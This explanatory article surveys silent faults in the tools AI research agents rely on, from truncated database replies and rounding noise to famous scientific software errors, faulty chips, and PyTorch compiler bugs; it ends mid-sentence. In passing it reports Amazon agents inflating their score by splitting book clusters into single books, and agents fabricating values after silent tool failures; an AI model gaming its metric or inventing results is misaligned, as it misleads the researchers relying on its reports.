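# How AI research agents can detect silent faults in their own tools

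## What is a silent fault, and why is it hard to see?

A silent fault is a defect in software, hardware or data access that produces a plausible but wrong result with no crash, warning or error message. Suppose an AI agent asks a database for all its records on a protein. The database holds 10,000 but sends at most 1,000 per request, so the agent receives the first 1,000 with a status code indicating success. It averages a measurement over them and reports the result as the average for all the records. No step failed and the average looks reasonable, but it may be badly off. If the database lists its entries by date or laboratory, the first 1,000 can differ systematically from the other 9,000.

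The example is adapted from *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026), an audit of biology tools that calls the last step, where a partial reply becomes a claim about the whole, "silent amplification". The fault lies in the path from the data to the claim, even when each component behaves as its makers intended. Arguably the database has no defect, since its manual may mention the limit, but this makes no difference to whoever reads the agent's report. The terms "silent error", "silent bug" and "silent failure" also appear in the literature, mostly with much the same meaning.

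### Research agents and their toolchains

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, runs them through tools and reports the results with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot that discusses research, it chooses next steps itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent only if the system, rather than a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of the work.

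Some agents carry out every stage of research. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five consecutive runs went from choosing a question to a revised paper whose results others can recompute, all on a laptop and with no research input from humans. Other agents repeat one narrow task many times. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents at Amazon tried to improve the models behind book recommendations. The agent changes the training script or its settings, trains a model, reads a score from an evaluation program that it cannot alter, keeps the change if the score went up, and starts again. The agents ran more than 220 experiments this way, and a single pass took 9 to 19 hours in the slower of the two systems.

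Both kinds of agent learn about their subject only through a toolchain, which is everything a result passes through between the raw data and the number in the report. The table lists the toolchain's layers in order, with a hypothetical silent fault for each.

| Layer | What it does | A possible silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Holds the records and answers queries | Sends the first 1,000 of 10,000 records |
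| Wrapper | Connects the agent to a tool, passing on its requests and returning the output | Drops the column that gives the units |
| Analysis code | Filters, fits and summarises the data | Matches two tables on the wrong identifier |
| Library | Supplies ready-made routines for statistics or model training | Returns a wrong variance for one unusual shape of input |
| Compiler | Translates code into instructions for a chip | Leaves out a step that the result depends on |
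| Chip | Carries out the arithmetic | Returns a wrong product now and then |
| Scoring code | Turns the output into the score that the agent acts on | Counts a blank answer as correct |

The order is a simplification, since compilers and chips sit beneath all the code, including the scoring code. Researchers have also studied some layers more than others. According to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026), earlier work on wrong results in AI software dealt mainly with libraries and users' own programs, and neglected compilers.

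The agent often writes its own analysis code, and when it reuses a script later, it may treat the output as it would the output of a well-tested library. Scoring code determines which results are kept. The Amazon agents never checked whether their score measured the right thing. One of them found that it could raise the score by splitting the books into ever finer clusters, until the deepest levels of the catalogue held single books. The problem there was a badly chosen measure, not a bug, but an agent that doesn't check its score would presumably accept a buggy one just as readily. If a bug inflates some scores, a loop that keeps whatever scores higher will tend to collect the changes that trigger it.

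### Loud failures and silent faults

A loud failure, such as a crash, a timeout or a refused request, is easy for an agent to notice. The agent can read the message, try something else, or report that the data were unavailable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists detecting failed experiments and retrying them with modified parameters among the abilities a research agent needs. An agent can't catch a silent fault this way, because the experiment doesn't appear to have failed.

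*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents reported a failure honestly when the tool's reply marked it as one, and that invented values came mostly from cases where the reply did not. Similarly, in *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), agents working on astrophysics tasks without added context failed mainly by running valid code that produced believable but incorrect results.

Silent faults also tend to go unrepaired, because people rarely file a bug report about a program that seems to work. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found 31 previously unreported silent bugs in PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. Of these, 74% had been in the code for more than three years.

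### Why persistence decides whether a retry helps

Faults also differ in how consistently they occur. A persistent fault, such as the capped database, gives the same wrong result each time the same work runs in the same environment. A transient fault appears on only some runs, for instance when two processes write to one file in an unlucky order, or when a chip miscalculates only while it is hot.

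Some faults depend on the environment. They recur reliably on one machine, or under one version of a library, and never appear elsewhere. An agent can't tell such a fault from any other persistent fault until it moves the work to another environment.

A retry sends the same request again, so it can help only if something relevant has changed since the first attempt. Transient faults often clear by themselves, but a persistent fault remains, and the agent receives the same first thousand records again. This may do harm, because the agent can easily mistake two identical answers for confirmation.

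*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested a simple retry against silent faults that occur once and silent faults that repeat on every call. The software around the agent sent every call twice and passed on only the second reply. When the fault occurred only once, agents completed 60.4% of their tasks with the retry, compared with 47.6% with the far more elaborate safeguard that the paper proposes. When the fault repeated on every call, agents gave a wrong answer in 74.4% of runs with the retry and 74.0% without it.

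Retrying works best on failures that the agent could see anyway. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a test environment with nine kinds of tool fault and chose how each would respond to a retry. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases, which are all loud, clear on half of all retries. Truncated and malformed data, which arrive in replies that look successful, come back degraded every time. These settings were design choices and don't show how common each kind of fault is in practice, but they match ordinary experience of such tools.

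A retry also needs a trigger, which for most software is an error message. In the same experiments, the test environment applied a truncation or malformed-data fault in 609 runs, and in 554 of them the agent repeated the affected call at most once. The count includes 84 runs in which the truncation fault changed nothing because the reply had nothing to truncate, for example when it was a single row.

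### The oracle problem

Recognising a silent fault requires some idea of what the program should have returned, whereas a crash is obvious without it. In software testing, an oracle is any means of telling whether an output is correct, and the oracle problem is the lack of one. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) counts this problem among the most significant challenges in software testing.

The problem is acute in research because people run experiments and simulations when they don't know the result, so there is usually no known answer to check against. Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies and found such oracle problems among the main things that make scientific programs hard to test. They also mention scientists who believed they had to change their physical model or invent a new algorithm, and who later traced the trouble to small faults in the code.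 When nobody knows the expected value, a surprising number may be a discovery or a bug, and people can't tell which from the number alone. A bug that produces an unsurprising number can be even harder to catch, because nobody has a reason to look for it.

Some errors can be detected without knowing the correct answer. A probability of 1.4, for example, is always wrong. But such checks catch implausible results, and a silent fault produces plausible ones. Zhang and colleagues sorted the silent bugs of deep learning libraries into nine types and found that eight lack a fully general oracle, meaning a way to tell whether a result is correct. The exception is a wrong gradient. The gradient determines how training adjusts a model, and a tester can check it numerically by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the output changes. No similar method exists for an ordinary wrong output,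 so someone has to work out what that particular function should return for that particular input. Zhang and colleagues calculate that covering nine types of bug across 100,000 test cases would take 900,000 separate oracles.

Formal mathematics is one of a few fields that do better, because a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks each step of a proof, serves as the oracle. Ding and colleagues treat this as the purest case of research with verification built in, but most experiments have no comparable check.

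### Rounding noise

When the correct result isn't known, an agent can compute it with two different programs and see whether they agree, but two correct programs often disagree slightly.

Computers store most numbers in a fixed number of binary digits. Double precision, the usual format in scientific work, uses 64 of them, enough for about 16 decimal digits. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, much as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer stores the nearest number that it has. After each addition it rounds again. Walking Randomly's *Floating point addition is not associative*, a blog post with a long discussion beneath it, contains a standard example:

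- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001. The first sum comes out as 0.30000000000000004, and the small excess carries over into the total.
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Here the first sum comes out as exactly 0.5, and no excess arises.

The brackets make no difference in exact arithmetic, but they change the answer in double precision. Both calculations are correct, and their answers differ by about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, with no other double-precision number between them. Such small differences between correct results are called rounding noise.

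Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, give the general rule. If fl(a + b) stands for the sum that the computer stores, then

fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where δ is the relative rounding error and u, the unit roundoff, is a constant of the number format. Machine epsilon is the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the format can hold, and u is half of it. In double precision machine epsilon is 2⁻⁵², or about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

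One such error hardly ever matters, but a long calculation makes billions of them and feeds early results into later steps. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) note in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* that errors build up in iterative algorithms and that deep learning is sometimes extremely sensitive to them.

The order of additions can change even when nothing is wrong. A graphics processor adds up a long list by splitting it into parts, summing the parts in parallel and merging the totals. Using four processors instead of two changes where the list is split. Some programs merge partial totals in whatever order they arrive, so even two runs on the same machine can differ.

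AI training makes this worse by using low-precision formats, which save memory and time by keeping fewer digits. BF16 is a 16-bit format with a machine epsilon of about 0.008, so it holds between two and three significant decimal digits. MXFP4 averages 4.25 bits per number by storing 4-bit values in blocks of 32 that share one scale factor.

At this precision, the order of addition can greatly change a sum. Just above 256, BF16 can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. A program that adds a thousand ones in BF16, one at a time, therefore gets stuck at 256, while one that adds them in ten groups of a hundred and then sums the groups gets 1,000. Practical systems avoid the largest errors by keeping running totals in a wider format, but the order still affects the result. When Rhyner and colleagues split a language model across four processors instead of two, 18 times as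 many of its predicted words and word fragments changed under MXFP4 as under BF16.

A difference between two results therefore does not prove a fault. Testers set a tolerance, the largest difference they will attribute to rounding noise, but choosing a good one is difficult. The border between noise and fault is also not always sharp. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reports of silent errors in software that runs language models and traced about 19.4% of the problems to unstable rounding alone, with no mistake in the program's logic. Such rounding problems can still lower a model's scores on standard tests.

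### The detection practices

Since a full oracle is rarely available, testers and scientists rely on partial substitutes:

- A rerun repeats the same work in the same environment and compares the results.
- A cross-platform rerun repeats the work on a different kind of machine or under different software versions.
- Differential testing gives the same input to two or more implementations and investigates where their outputs differ; one of them may be a reference implementation, a simpler or better tested program whose output serves as the standard.
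- A known-answer test runs a tool on an input whose correct output the tester knows beforehand.
- A metamorphic test checks a metamorphic relation, which is a known relation between the outputs for two related inputs: shuffling the rows of a table, for example, should leave the average unchanged apart from rounding noise.
- A provenance record sets down the data, code, settings, software versions and machines that produced a result.
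- An independent reimplementation is a second program, which someone writes from the description of the method without sight of the first, in the hope of avoiding correlated failure, where two implementations fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

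## What silent errors have been found in scientific software?

Silent faults damaged research long before AI agents began doing it. Scientists have traced wrong results to spreadsheets, statistics packages, a search program and small scripts written for a single laboratory. Four cases are documented in enough detail to show how the fault worked and how it was found, and retraction notices describe others more briefly.

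### A mirrored protein structure

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers with incorrect structures for MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that carry molecules across bacterial membranes. Chang, Roth and colleagues withdrew the three *Science* papers in *Retraction* (2006), and two more retractions followed in other journals. By Chang's account, the cause was about ten lines of code in a data-processing program.

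The group used X-ray crystallography, which reconstructs a molecule's shape from the way its crystals scatter X-rays. The scattered beams come in pairs: a beam with the label (h, k, l), three whole numbers, has a partner with the label (−h, −k, −l). Heavy atoms in the crystal make the two differ slightly in strength. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, writes this "anomalous difference" as

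Δ = |F(h, k, l)| − |F(−h, −k, −l)|,

where |F| is the amplitude of a beam. The program that calculated amplitudes from the measured intensities gave each beam the value of its partner, so every Δ had the wrong sign.

Crystallographers need that sign to tell a molecule from its mirror image. The data allow two mirror-image arrangements of the heavy atoms, and with good data only the correct one leads to a readable map of the protein. If the sign is wrong, the mirrored arrangement gives the readable map, and the protein in it is mirrored too. Jeffrey deliberately reversed the sign in two sound data sets and found the usual quality statistics almost unchanged. A sharp map would still have revealed the error, because only mirror-image amino acids would fit it. But Chang's first map had a resolution of 4.5 ångströms, which makes it very hard to see even which way a helix winds.

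The group built a model with normal geometry into the mirrored map, so nearly every atom was in the wrong place. The model fitted the data poorly, which was a warning sign, but the group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once. That lowered the free R factor, an error score calculated on data held back from the fitting, by seven percentage points. Leaving out the weakest measurements improved the fit further. In Jeffrey's judgement, the group seems to have put getting a publishable score ahead of checking the model against the map.

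Other scientists doubted the 2001 structure from the start because it did not fit earlier biochemical results. The biochemist Christopher Higgins told Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Nobody else had imaged a whole transporter of this family, so the doubters had no other structure to compare with Chang's. In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher published the structure of a related protein, Sav1866. According to Greg Miller's news story in *Science*, which Urederra reposted in *An honest mistake*, Locher put the two structures on a screen and saw within minutes that Chang's was inverted. Chang then quickly found the fault.

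By then, the five papers had been cited 729 times. Petsko (2007) reports in *And the second shall be first* that several scientists had been unable to publish results that contradicted the incorrect structures, and that at least one lost a grant because of such results.

Comparing the MsbA structure with the known structure of part of a similar protein might not have helped. Jeffrey later tried this with a segment that the two proteins share. For one of the bacterial species, the retracted model matched the known segment slightly better than the corrected model did.

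Gawrylewski describes the program as Chang's own, but in Miller's story Chang says he inherited it from another laboratory. The code never became public, according to *errors due to research software*, a GitHub list of such cases, which also notes that the crystallographer Brian Matthews questioned the group's explanation. Jeffrey's test shows that a flipped sign is enough to produce a convincing map, but it can't show what the original program did.

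### Gene names that turn into dates

Microsoft Excel converts text that looks like a date into a date. When someone opens or pastes a list of genes, SEPT2 becomes "2-Sep" and MARCH1 becomes "1-Mar", with no message. Excel also converts some laboratory identifiers to numbers. It reads 2310009E13 as scientific notation and displays 2.31E+19. Once the user saves the file, the original names are lost.

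A 2004 paper in *BMC Bioinformatics* reported that Excel can convert gene names to dates or numbers. For *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) used a script to search for converted names in the supplementary files of 18 journals, then checked every suspect file by hand. They found the error in 704 of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel (19.6%). Even in *BMC Bioinformatics*, the share was 13.8%.

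In a follow-up survey, *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) scanned genomics papers published from 2014 to 2020 and confirmed errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists, or 30.9%. That rate is about 50% higher than the first survey's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the second survey covered many more journals and its script also recognised gene names that had become five-digit numbers. (Excel stores a date as a count of days since the start of 1900, so a converted gene can look like 42,000 or so.) Within the second survey, the share barely changed, from 30.1% in 2014 to 31.4% in 2020, so the publicity around the first survey seems to have had little effect. Both surveys' percentages leave out papers without Excel gene lists. The affected papers make up about 2% of all 166,139 articles screened in the second survey.

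The script doesn't catch every variant. Excel's conversions depend on the language of the user's computer. Abeysooriya and colleagues found AGO2 converted to "Aug-02", probably on a machine set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, and TAMM41 converted to "Jan-41", apparently because *tammikuu* is Finnish for January.

It is unclear how much harm this did. Some scientists argue that the errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions, but neither survey tested that. The errors more clearly harm people who reuse the lists. In 166 of the 987 faulty files in the first survey, nothing else in the file identified the gene, so a reader could not recover its name. An agent that analyses data in Python won't cause this conversion, but if it downloads such a file, it will import the converted names and may then drop the unrecognised entries without reporting it.

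This error is surprisingly easy to check for. No gene is named "2-Sep", and sorting the column groups the dates and numbers at one end. The committee that names human genes eventually renamed the most vulnerable ones, so that SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, and Microsoft released an update in 2023 to stop the conversion. Neither change repairs the files already published, and many other species still have genes with date-like names.

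### False positives in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels, as a rough guide to neural activity. Researchers test each voxel for a response to some task, and with so many tests, a few will always pass by chance. One way to deal with this is cluster inference, in which the software keeps the voxels that pass a preliminary threshold, then tests whether any group of neighbouring voxels is too large to be a coincidence. In the usual setting, only 5% of analyses should report any clusters when there is no real effect.

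Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested that promise in *Cluster failure* (2016). They took real scans of people at rest and analysed them with three widely used packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, as though the people had been doing a task, so any response to the task was false. They ran 3 million random group analyses. With a lenient preliminary threshold (p = 0.01), the rate of false findings reached 50% or more, according to Nichols's summary on the NISOx blog, *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). With a strict threshold (p = 0.001), it was much lower, though nearly always above 5%.

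The main cause was a wrong assumption about noise. Values in neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, and the packages assumed that this correlation fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it fades more slowly, and it varies across the brain. Chance therefore produces large clusters more often than the formula predicts. A programmer who checked the code against the formula would have found nothing wrong. All three packages made the same kind of assumption, so agreement between them didn't show that their results were right. Earlier tests used simulated noise that followed the assumed curve, so they couldn't detect the error.

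The separate coding bug was in 3dClustSim, an AFNI program that calculates how large a cluster must be to count as significant. For 15 years, until the maintainers fixed the bug in May 2015, the program in effect searched too small an image. Large clusters are less likely to arise by chance in a smaller image, so the program set the size threshold too low and overstated significance. Eklund's group found the bug while testing the three packages.

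Press reports confused the bug with the faulty assumption. The Register (2016) used the bug as its example of what was wrong with the software, and Brown and Behrmann, in *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, describe headlines that blamed the bug for the whole problem. In a letter published alongside theirs in 2017, Robert Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, reran the tests with the old and the corrected program. The correction typically lowered the false positive rate by no more than about 3 to 5 percentage points at the lenient threshold and 1 to 2 at the strict one. The maintainers had an interest in that result, but they also pointed out that the original paper's figures showed similar rates for all three packages, although only AFNI had the bug. The assumption was clearly the main cause of the high false positive rates.

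How many studies did it affect? The 2016 paper said that its results questioned the validity of some 40,000, which was roughly the number of all fMRI papers. Nichols soon regretted the number and worked out a better one from surveys of the literature:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600.

The factors are the share of papers with original data, the share of those that corrected for multiple tests, the share of those that used cluster inference, and the share of those with a lenient threshold. Without the last factor, the result is about 15,000 papers. Nichols rounded the final figure to 3,500. The journal, *PNAS*, at first declined to print a correction because the correction concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed.

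Not all of those 3,500 papers are wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better test. Researchers also disagreed about how new the finding was. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping using random field* argues that the method fails only at low thresholds, and that this failure was well known and consistent with the underlying theory. Even if that is right, thousands of papers had used low thresholds.

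### A search option that many users misread

BLAST, which the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) maintains, searches a database for sequences similar to a given piece of DNA or protein. Its `max_target_seqs` option sets the "number of aligned sequences to keep", according to the manual. Many users took this to mean that a limit of 10 returns the ten best matches. Some set the limit to 1 and treated the single result as the best match in the database.

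In November 2015, the user sujaikumar showed in *NCBI blastp bug* that BLAST's limit on the number of results could change the top match. For one protein fragment, a search with a limit of 100 gave a parasitic worm as the best match, and the 100 results included no bacteria. With a limit of 500, the best match was a bacterium. The two searches would have given opposite answers to anyone using BLAST to find out whether a gene had come from bacteria.

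NCBI replied that it did not consider this a bug, but agreed that it should document the behaviour better. BLAST first scores candidates quickly, without allowing for gaps in the alignment, and then rescores the remaining ones with gaps. It applies the limit in both phases, so it can discard a sequence early that would have ranked at the top after rescoring.

The problem could also affect users who never set the option, because BLAST applies a limit of 500 by default. In 2017 another commenter on the same page added 643 sequences to a database of 9,111, and a match that should have ranked fifth disappeared from the results. It came back when the commenter raised the limit.

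In 2018, a journal published a letter about the issue by Shah, Nute and colleagues, *Misunderstood parameter of NCBI BLAST impacts the correctness of bioinformatics workflows*. According to the letter's opening, as quoted in the forum thread *An interesting paper that I just wanted to share it with Biostars*, BLAST returns the first N sufficiently good matches it finds, so the result depends on the order of the database.

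The maintainers studied the letter's test case and concluded instead that most of what it showed was a bug. In 2012 they had added an "overly aggressive optimization" to DNA searches that went wrong in alignments with extremely many gaps. They removed it in version 2.8.1, in December 2018. Peter Cock, a bioinformatician who had followed the problem since 2015, then ran the test case through 15 versions of the program. In *An overly aggressive optimization in BLASTN and MegaBLAST* (2019), Cock dates the fault to version 2.2.28, released in March 2013, so it had gone unnoticed for more than five years. The fix alone corrected nine of the ten test queries. The tenth still went wrong because several copies of the same sequence crowded the true best match out of the early phase.

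The bug and the early cut-off had therefore produced the same symptom, strange top results. The bug probably went unnoticed for longer because NCBI had already explained the cut-off, which seemed to account for users' complaints. The cut-off is still part of the design. BLAST now warns users who set a limit below five that they may not see all equivalent matches, as NCBI's *BLAST 2.8.1 with new databases and better performance* (2019) announced.

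The amount of damage is again unclear. In one large test, *iBLAST*, a program that searches a database in smaller pieces, recovered 13,171 better-scoring matches that ordinary BLAST had missed, or 1.57% of the top matches. The share is small, but the output doesn't show which queries are affected.

Correcting software can also change its results. *FairFlow* ran the same queries through a 2015 and a 2022 release of BLAST. The match scores were identical, but a correction made between the releases substantially changed the E-values, which estimate how many equally good matches would occur by chance. A later step in the analysis used the E-values to sort DNA fragments, so the final counts changed too.

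### Ordinary slips in analysis scripts

Most entries in *errors due to research software* are less famous than the big cases and probably more like the code that agents write every day. One chemistry script gave different results on different operating systems.

A study of blood pressure guidelines in the United States merged a participant file with a medication file that had several rows per person. The merge duplicated participants, increasing the sample from 10,198 to 24,989, and the authors retracted the paper in 2012. A study of autism and brain structure used a library function that returns the probability of the correct class if the user supplies the true labels, and the probability of a default class otherwise. Both outputs are valid probabilities, and the authors noticed the confusion only when they tried to replicate their own result. They retracted the paper in 2018.

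One mistake invalidated two heart-disease papers. A script replaced patients' names with anonymous codes that still matched blood samples to clinical records, and its output passed quality checks. Someone then ran the script again by accident, and it assigned random, incorrect codes. The study team never learned how or why this happened. The checks were sound, but they covered only the first output, which the second run replaced. An agent can fail the same way if it verifies a file at the start of a long job and later overwrites it.

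### Sorting the cases by mechanism

These errors fall into four groups. BLAST and the brain-imaging software each appear in two, because each had a coding bug and another kind of problem.

| Mechanism | Case | Evidence that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding slip | Chang's conversion program | Another laboratory's structure of a related protein |
| Coding slip | 3dClustSim in AFNI | An outside group's tests of three packages |
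| Coding slip | BLAST's 2012 optimisation | A published test case, which the maintainers then examined |
| Hidden data conversion | Gene names in Excel | A scan of published files for a known pattern |
| Wrong assumption | Cluster inference in fMRI | Real scans in which every positive was false |
| Misread documentation | `max_target_seqs` in BLAST | The same search with a different limit |
| Misread documentation | The function in the autism study | The authors' attempt to replicate their result |

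Rereading the code could, in principle, have exposed the coding slips. It would not have exposed the problem with cluster inference, where the code worked as intended, or the one with BLAST, where a user's own script doesn't show when the program applies its limit. The evidence that revealed these errors came from outside the original run, and the effort needed to get it varied widely. Solving the structure of Sav1866 was a major research project, whereas repeating a BLAST search with a higher limit takes one extra command.

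These cases don't show how common silent errors are, because they include only the errors that someone found. An incorrect protein structure might still be in the literature if the protein was obscure or the structure agreed with the biochemistry. The gene-name surveys do give an error rate, because researchers could scan every file for the same visible pattern, but they cover only one error in one kind of file. No comparable scan exists for flipped signs or bad merges, because the numbers they produce look ordinary.

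## What silent faults occur in the tools that AI agents use?

The programs in those cases mostly served one field or one laboratory. Research agents use such programs too, but their results also pass through layers that agents in every field share: chips, machine-learning libraries, compilers, wrappers around databases, and the code that scores each attempt. Silent faults have occurred in all of them. Researchers have sorted through thousands of bug reports about some layers, but for others there are only a few well-described cases.

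### Chips that miscalculate

A slightly defective chip can run for years. Most of its calculations come out right, but one operation on certain numbers gives a wrong answer, with no error signal. Engineers call this silent data corruption. The cause may be a manufacturing defect that the factory's tests missed, or later wear.

Two operators of very large data centres reported in 2021 that some cores, the independent processing units on a chip, silently compute wrong results. *Cores that don't count*, a paper by Google engineers, reported a few such cores for every several thousand machines. One of them made an encryption error that cancelled itself out when the same core decrypted the output, so the original text came back intact. Decrypting the output on any other core produced gibberish.

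Facebook, now Meta, published *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* in the same year. In its main case, files went missing from a database. The software calculated each file's size before decompressing it, and one step raised a number to a power. One core of one machine calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. The software treated a file with a calculated size of zero as empty and skipped it. When the company tested hundreds of thousands of machines, it found hundreds of processors with silent errors.

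A persistent fault of this kind can look transient to an agent that can't see which core runs its job, because the next run may use a healthy core.

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips running for weeks, so at least one chip is likely to have even a rare defect. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 graphics processors, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed six of them to silent data corruption. In 2025 Meta's engineers estimated that roughly one device in a thousand is faulty, which would mean about 16 in a cluster of that size. Both figures can include only the corruption that someone detected.

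*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compares training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because of silent corruption. The errors in individual calculations were mostly small, but the models drifted towards different final weights, and in some runs the loss (the error measure that training is meant to reduce) suddenly jumped. An engineer would probably notice a jump in the loss but not a slight difference in the weights, because a model with slightly different weights looks like any other.

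An agent that trains small models on a single processor will probably never get a defective one. If it does, the defect can distort every experiment the agent runs on that processor.

### Bugs in machine-learning libraries

For most agents, software bugs are probably a bigger danger than chip faults. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) did an early study of silent bugs, *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*. They read 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the part of Google's TensorFlow library that most users work with. They kept the 77 reports of bugs that others had reproduced, that the developers had since fixed, and that had caused no crash, hang or error message.

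The largest group was 23 bugs that caused wrong calculations. In 16 others the library mishandled a setting, and in 15 it displayed misleading information. Another ten damaged a model while saving or reloading it. In one of these, a small model scored 100% after training. The user saved it, immediately reloaded it and tested it on the same data, and it scored 50%, no better than guessing between two classes.

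A silent bug in how a library applies the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, could spoil an experiment. In one case, a user set the rate to zero partway through training, so the model should have stopped changing. The library kept using the old rate, and the parameter the user was watching fell from 0.90 almost to zero. An agent that compared several learning-rate schedules this way could have ended up comparing one schedule with itself.

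Smaller errors can mislead too. Keras processes data in batches and reports the average loss. Suppose that three examples form one batch of two, with a mean loss of 10, and one batch of one, with a loss of 9. The correct average counts the larger batch twice:

(2 × 10 + 1 × 9) / 3 ≈ 9.67.

Keras weighted both batches equally and reported 9.5. The bug affected only the reported number, not the training, and it disappeared whenever the data divided evenly into batches. An agent testing different batch sizes might have mistaken the difference for a real effect.

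The count of 77 overstates the number of wrong results, because the study defines "silent" broadly. One bug flooded the screen with a progress bar of thousands of equals signs, and four made programs run slowly or use too much memory. But the count also omits any bug that nobody had reported or fixed by then. Tambon and colleagues point out that users who see a strange result tend to suspect their own code before the library, so some bugs presumably go unreported.

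More recent work suggests that many such bugs remain. Zhang and colleagues found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, 96% of which the usual automatic check could not detect. That check runs the same operation on a CPU and a GPU and compares the results. In one known bug of this type, functions that manage temporary settings unexpectedly changed a setting for the whole program, such as whether PyTorch tracks gradients. They did this on both processors, so the results matched.

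Other tools check for silent errors during training, either by comparing the run with a trusted implementation, as TTrace does, or by checking rules that hold in healthy runs.

### Bugs in compilers

A compiler may rewrite a program to make it faster, but the new version should compute the same thing. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, does this while the program runs. It records the model's operations as a graph, simplifies the graph, merges operations that can run together, and generates low-level code for the chip. If any of these stages changes the program's meaning, the model still runs normally but computes something else.

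PyTorch's developers labelled 296 bug reports as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025. Of these, 138 concerned the compiler, and 57 of those described wrong output, almost as many as described crashes. One such bug kept OLMo, a large language model, from training properly.

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* studied the causes of silent compiler bugs using 116 closed reports, selected from 2,542 that mentioned the compiler. In each of the 116, the developers had confirmed wrong output, fixed it and explained the cause. The study then ran five automatic testing tools on PyTorch versions that contained 77 of these bugs. It counted a bug as found only if one of a tool's test programs failed before the developers' fix and passed after it.

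| Where the compiler went wrong | Bugs in the sample | Bugs in the trial | Found by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating and merging operations | 44 | 33 | 17 |
| Managing memory | 39 | 22 | 6 |
| Recording and reusing the graph | 23 | 15 | 0 |
| Other, such as wrong precision or settings | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 116 | 77 | 26 |

Bugs in how a compiler translates operations often appear only with unusual input, such as an empty table, a negative setting, or a very large number. For one mathematical function, the compiler left out a special case and used a less accurate formula instead.

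The memory bugs mostly involve two names for the same data. A program may create a second view of a table, such as one that shows only certain columns, and then change a value through that view. The change should also appear in the original table. In 17 of the 116 bugs, the compiler failed to account for the two names sharing memory, so a change was lost or written to the wrong place.

Some graph bugs arise when the compiler removes a step that seems to have no effect. In at least one case, it removed the step that set the random seed and gave no warning. Researchers set this number to make a run's "random" choices repeatable, so that they or others can reproduce a result exactly.

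Another graph bug shows why testing often misses these faults. To save time, the compiler keeps the graph from an earlier run and reuses it when nothing relevant has changed. In the example, a small model holds the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and returns the next number each time it runs. Six runs of the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The compiler did not detect that the model's internal counter was still changing, so it reused an outdated graph. The first four results were correct, so a test that ran the model only four times would have missed the fault.

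The testing tools generally run the compiled model once and compare its output with the uncompiled model's, so they would have missed this bug too. They also rarely generate programs with the features that cause errors in the graph recorder. Covering more operations would not have been enough, because for 13 of the 16 translation bugs that all five tools missed, at least one tool had tested the right operation, but never with the input that triggers the bug.

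The two best tools each found 12 bugs, including 7 that no other tool found, so running several tools helps. The study also introduces AlignGuard, a tool that uses a language model to alter existing test programs so they resemble the ones that exposed past bugs. AlignGuard found 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

This sample suggests that an agent shouldn't assume PyTorch's tests have caught every bug that could affect its model. Like the cases from scientific software, though, it doesn't show how common silent faults are, and many of the bugs occur only under rare conditions.

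### How a compiler fault made Claude pick the wrong words

A compiler bug can affect the language model itself. In August and September 2025, one caused some of Anthropic's Claude models to output words they should not have, as the company reports in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and sampling code then picks one at random from the likely candidates. Claude's sampling code takes the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and ignores the rest. This requires sorting probabilities spread over tens of chips, which is slow, so Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the k most probable tokens. The shortcut may make mistakes, but they should affect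 only the least probable candidates, which hardly ever matter.

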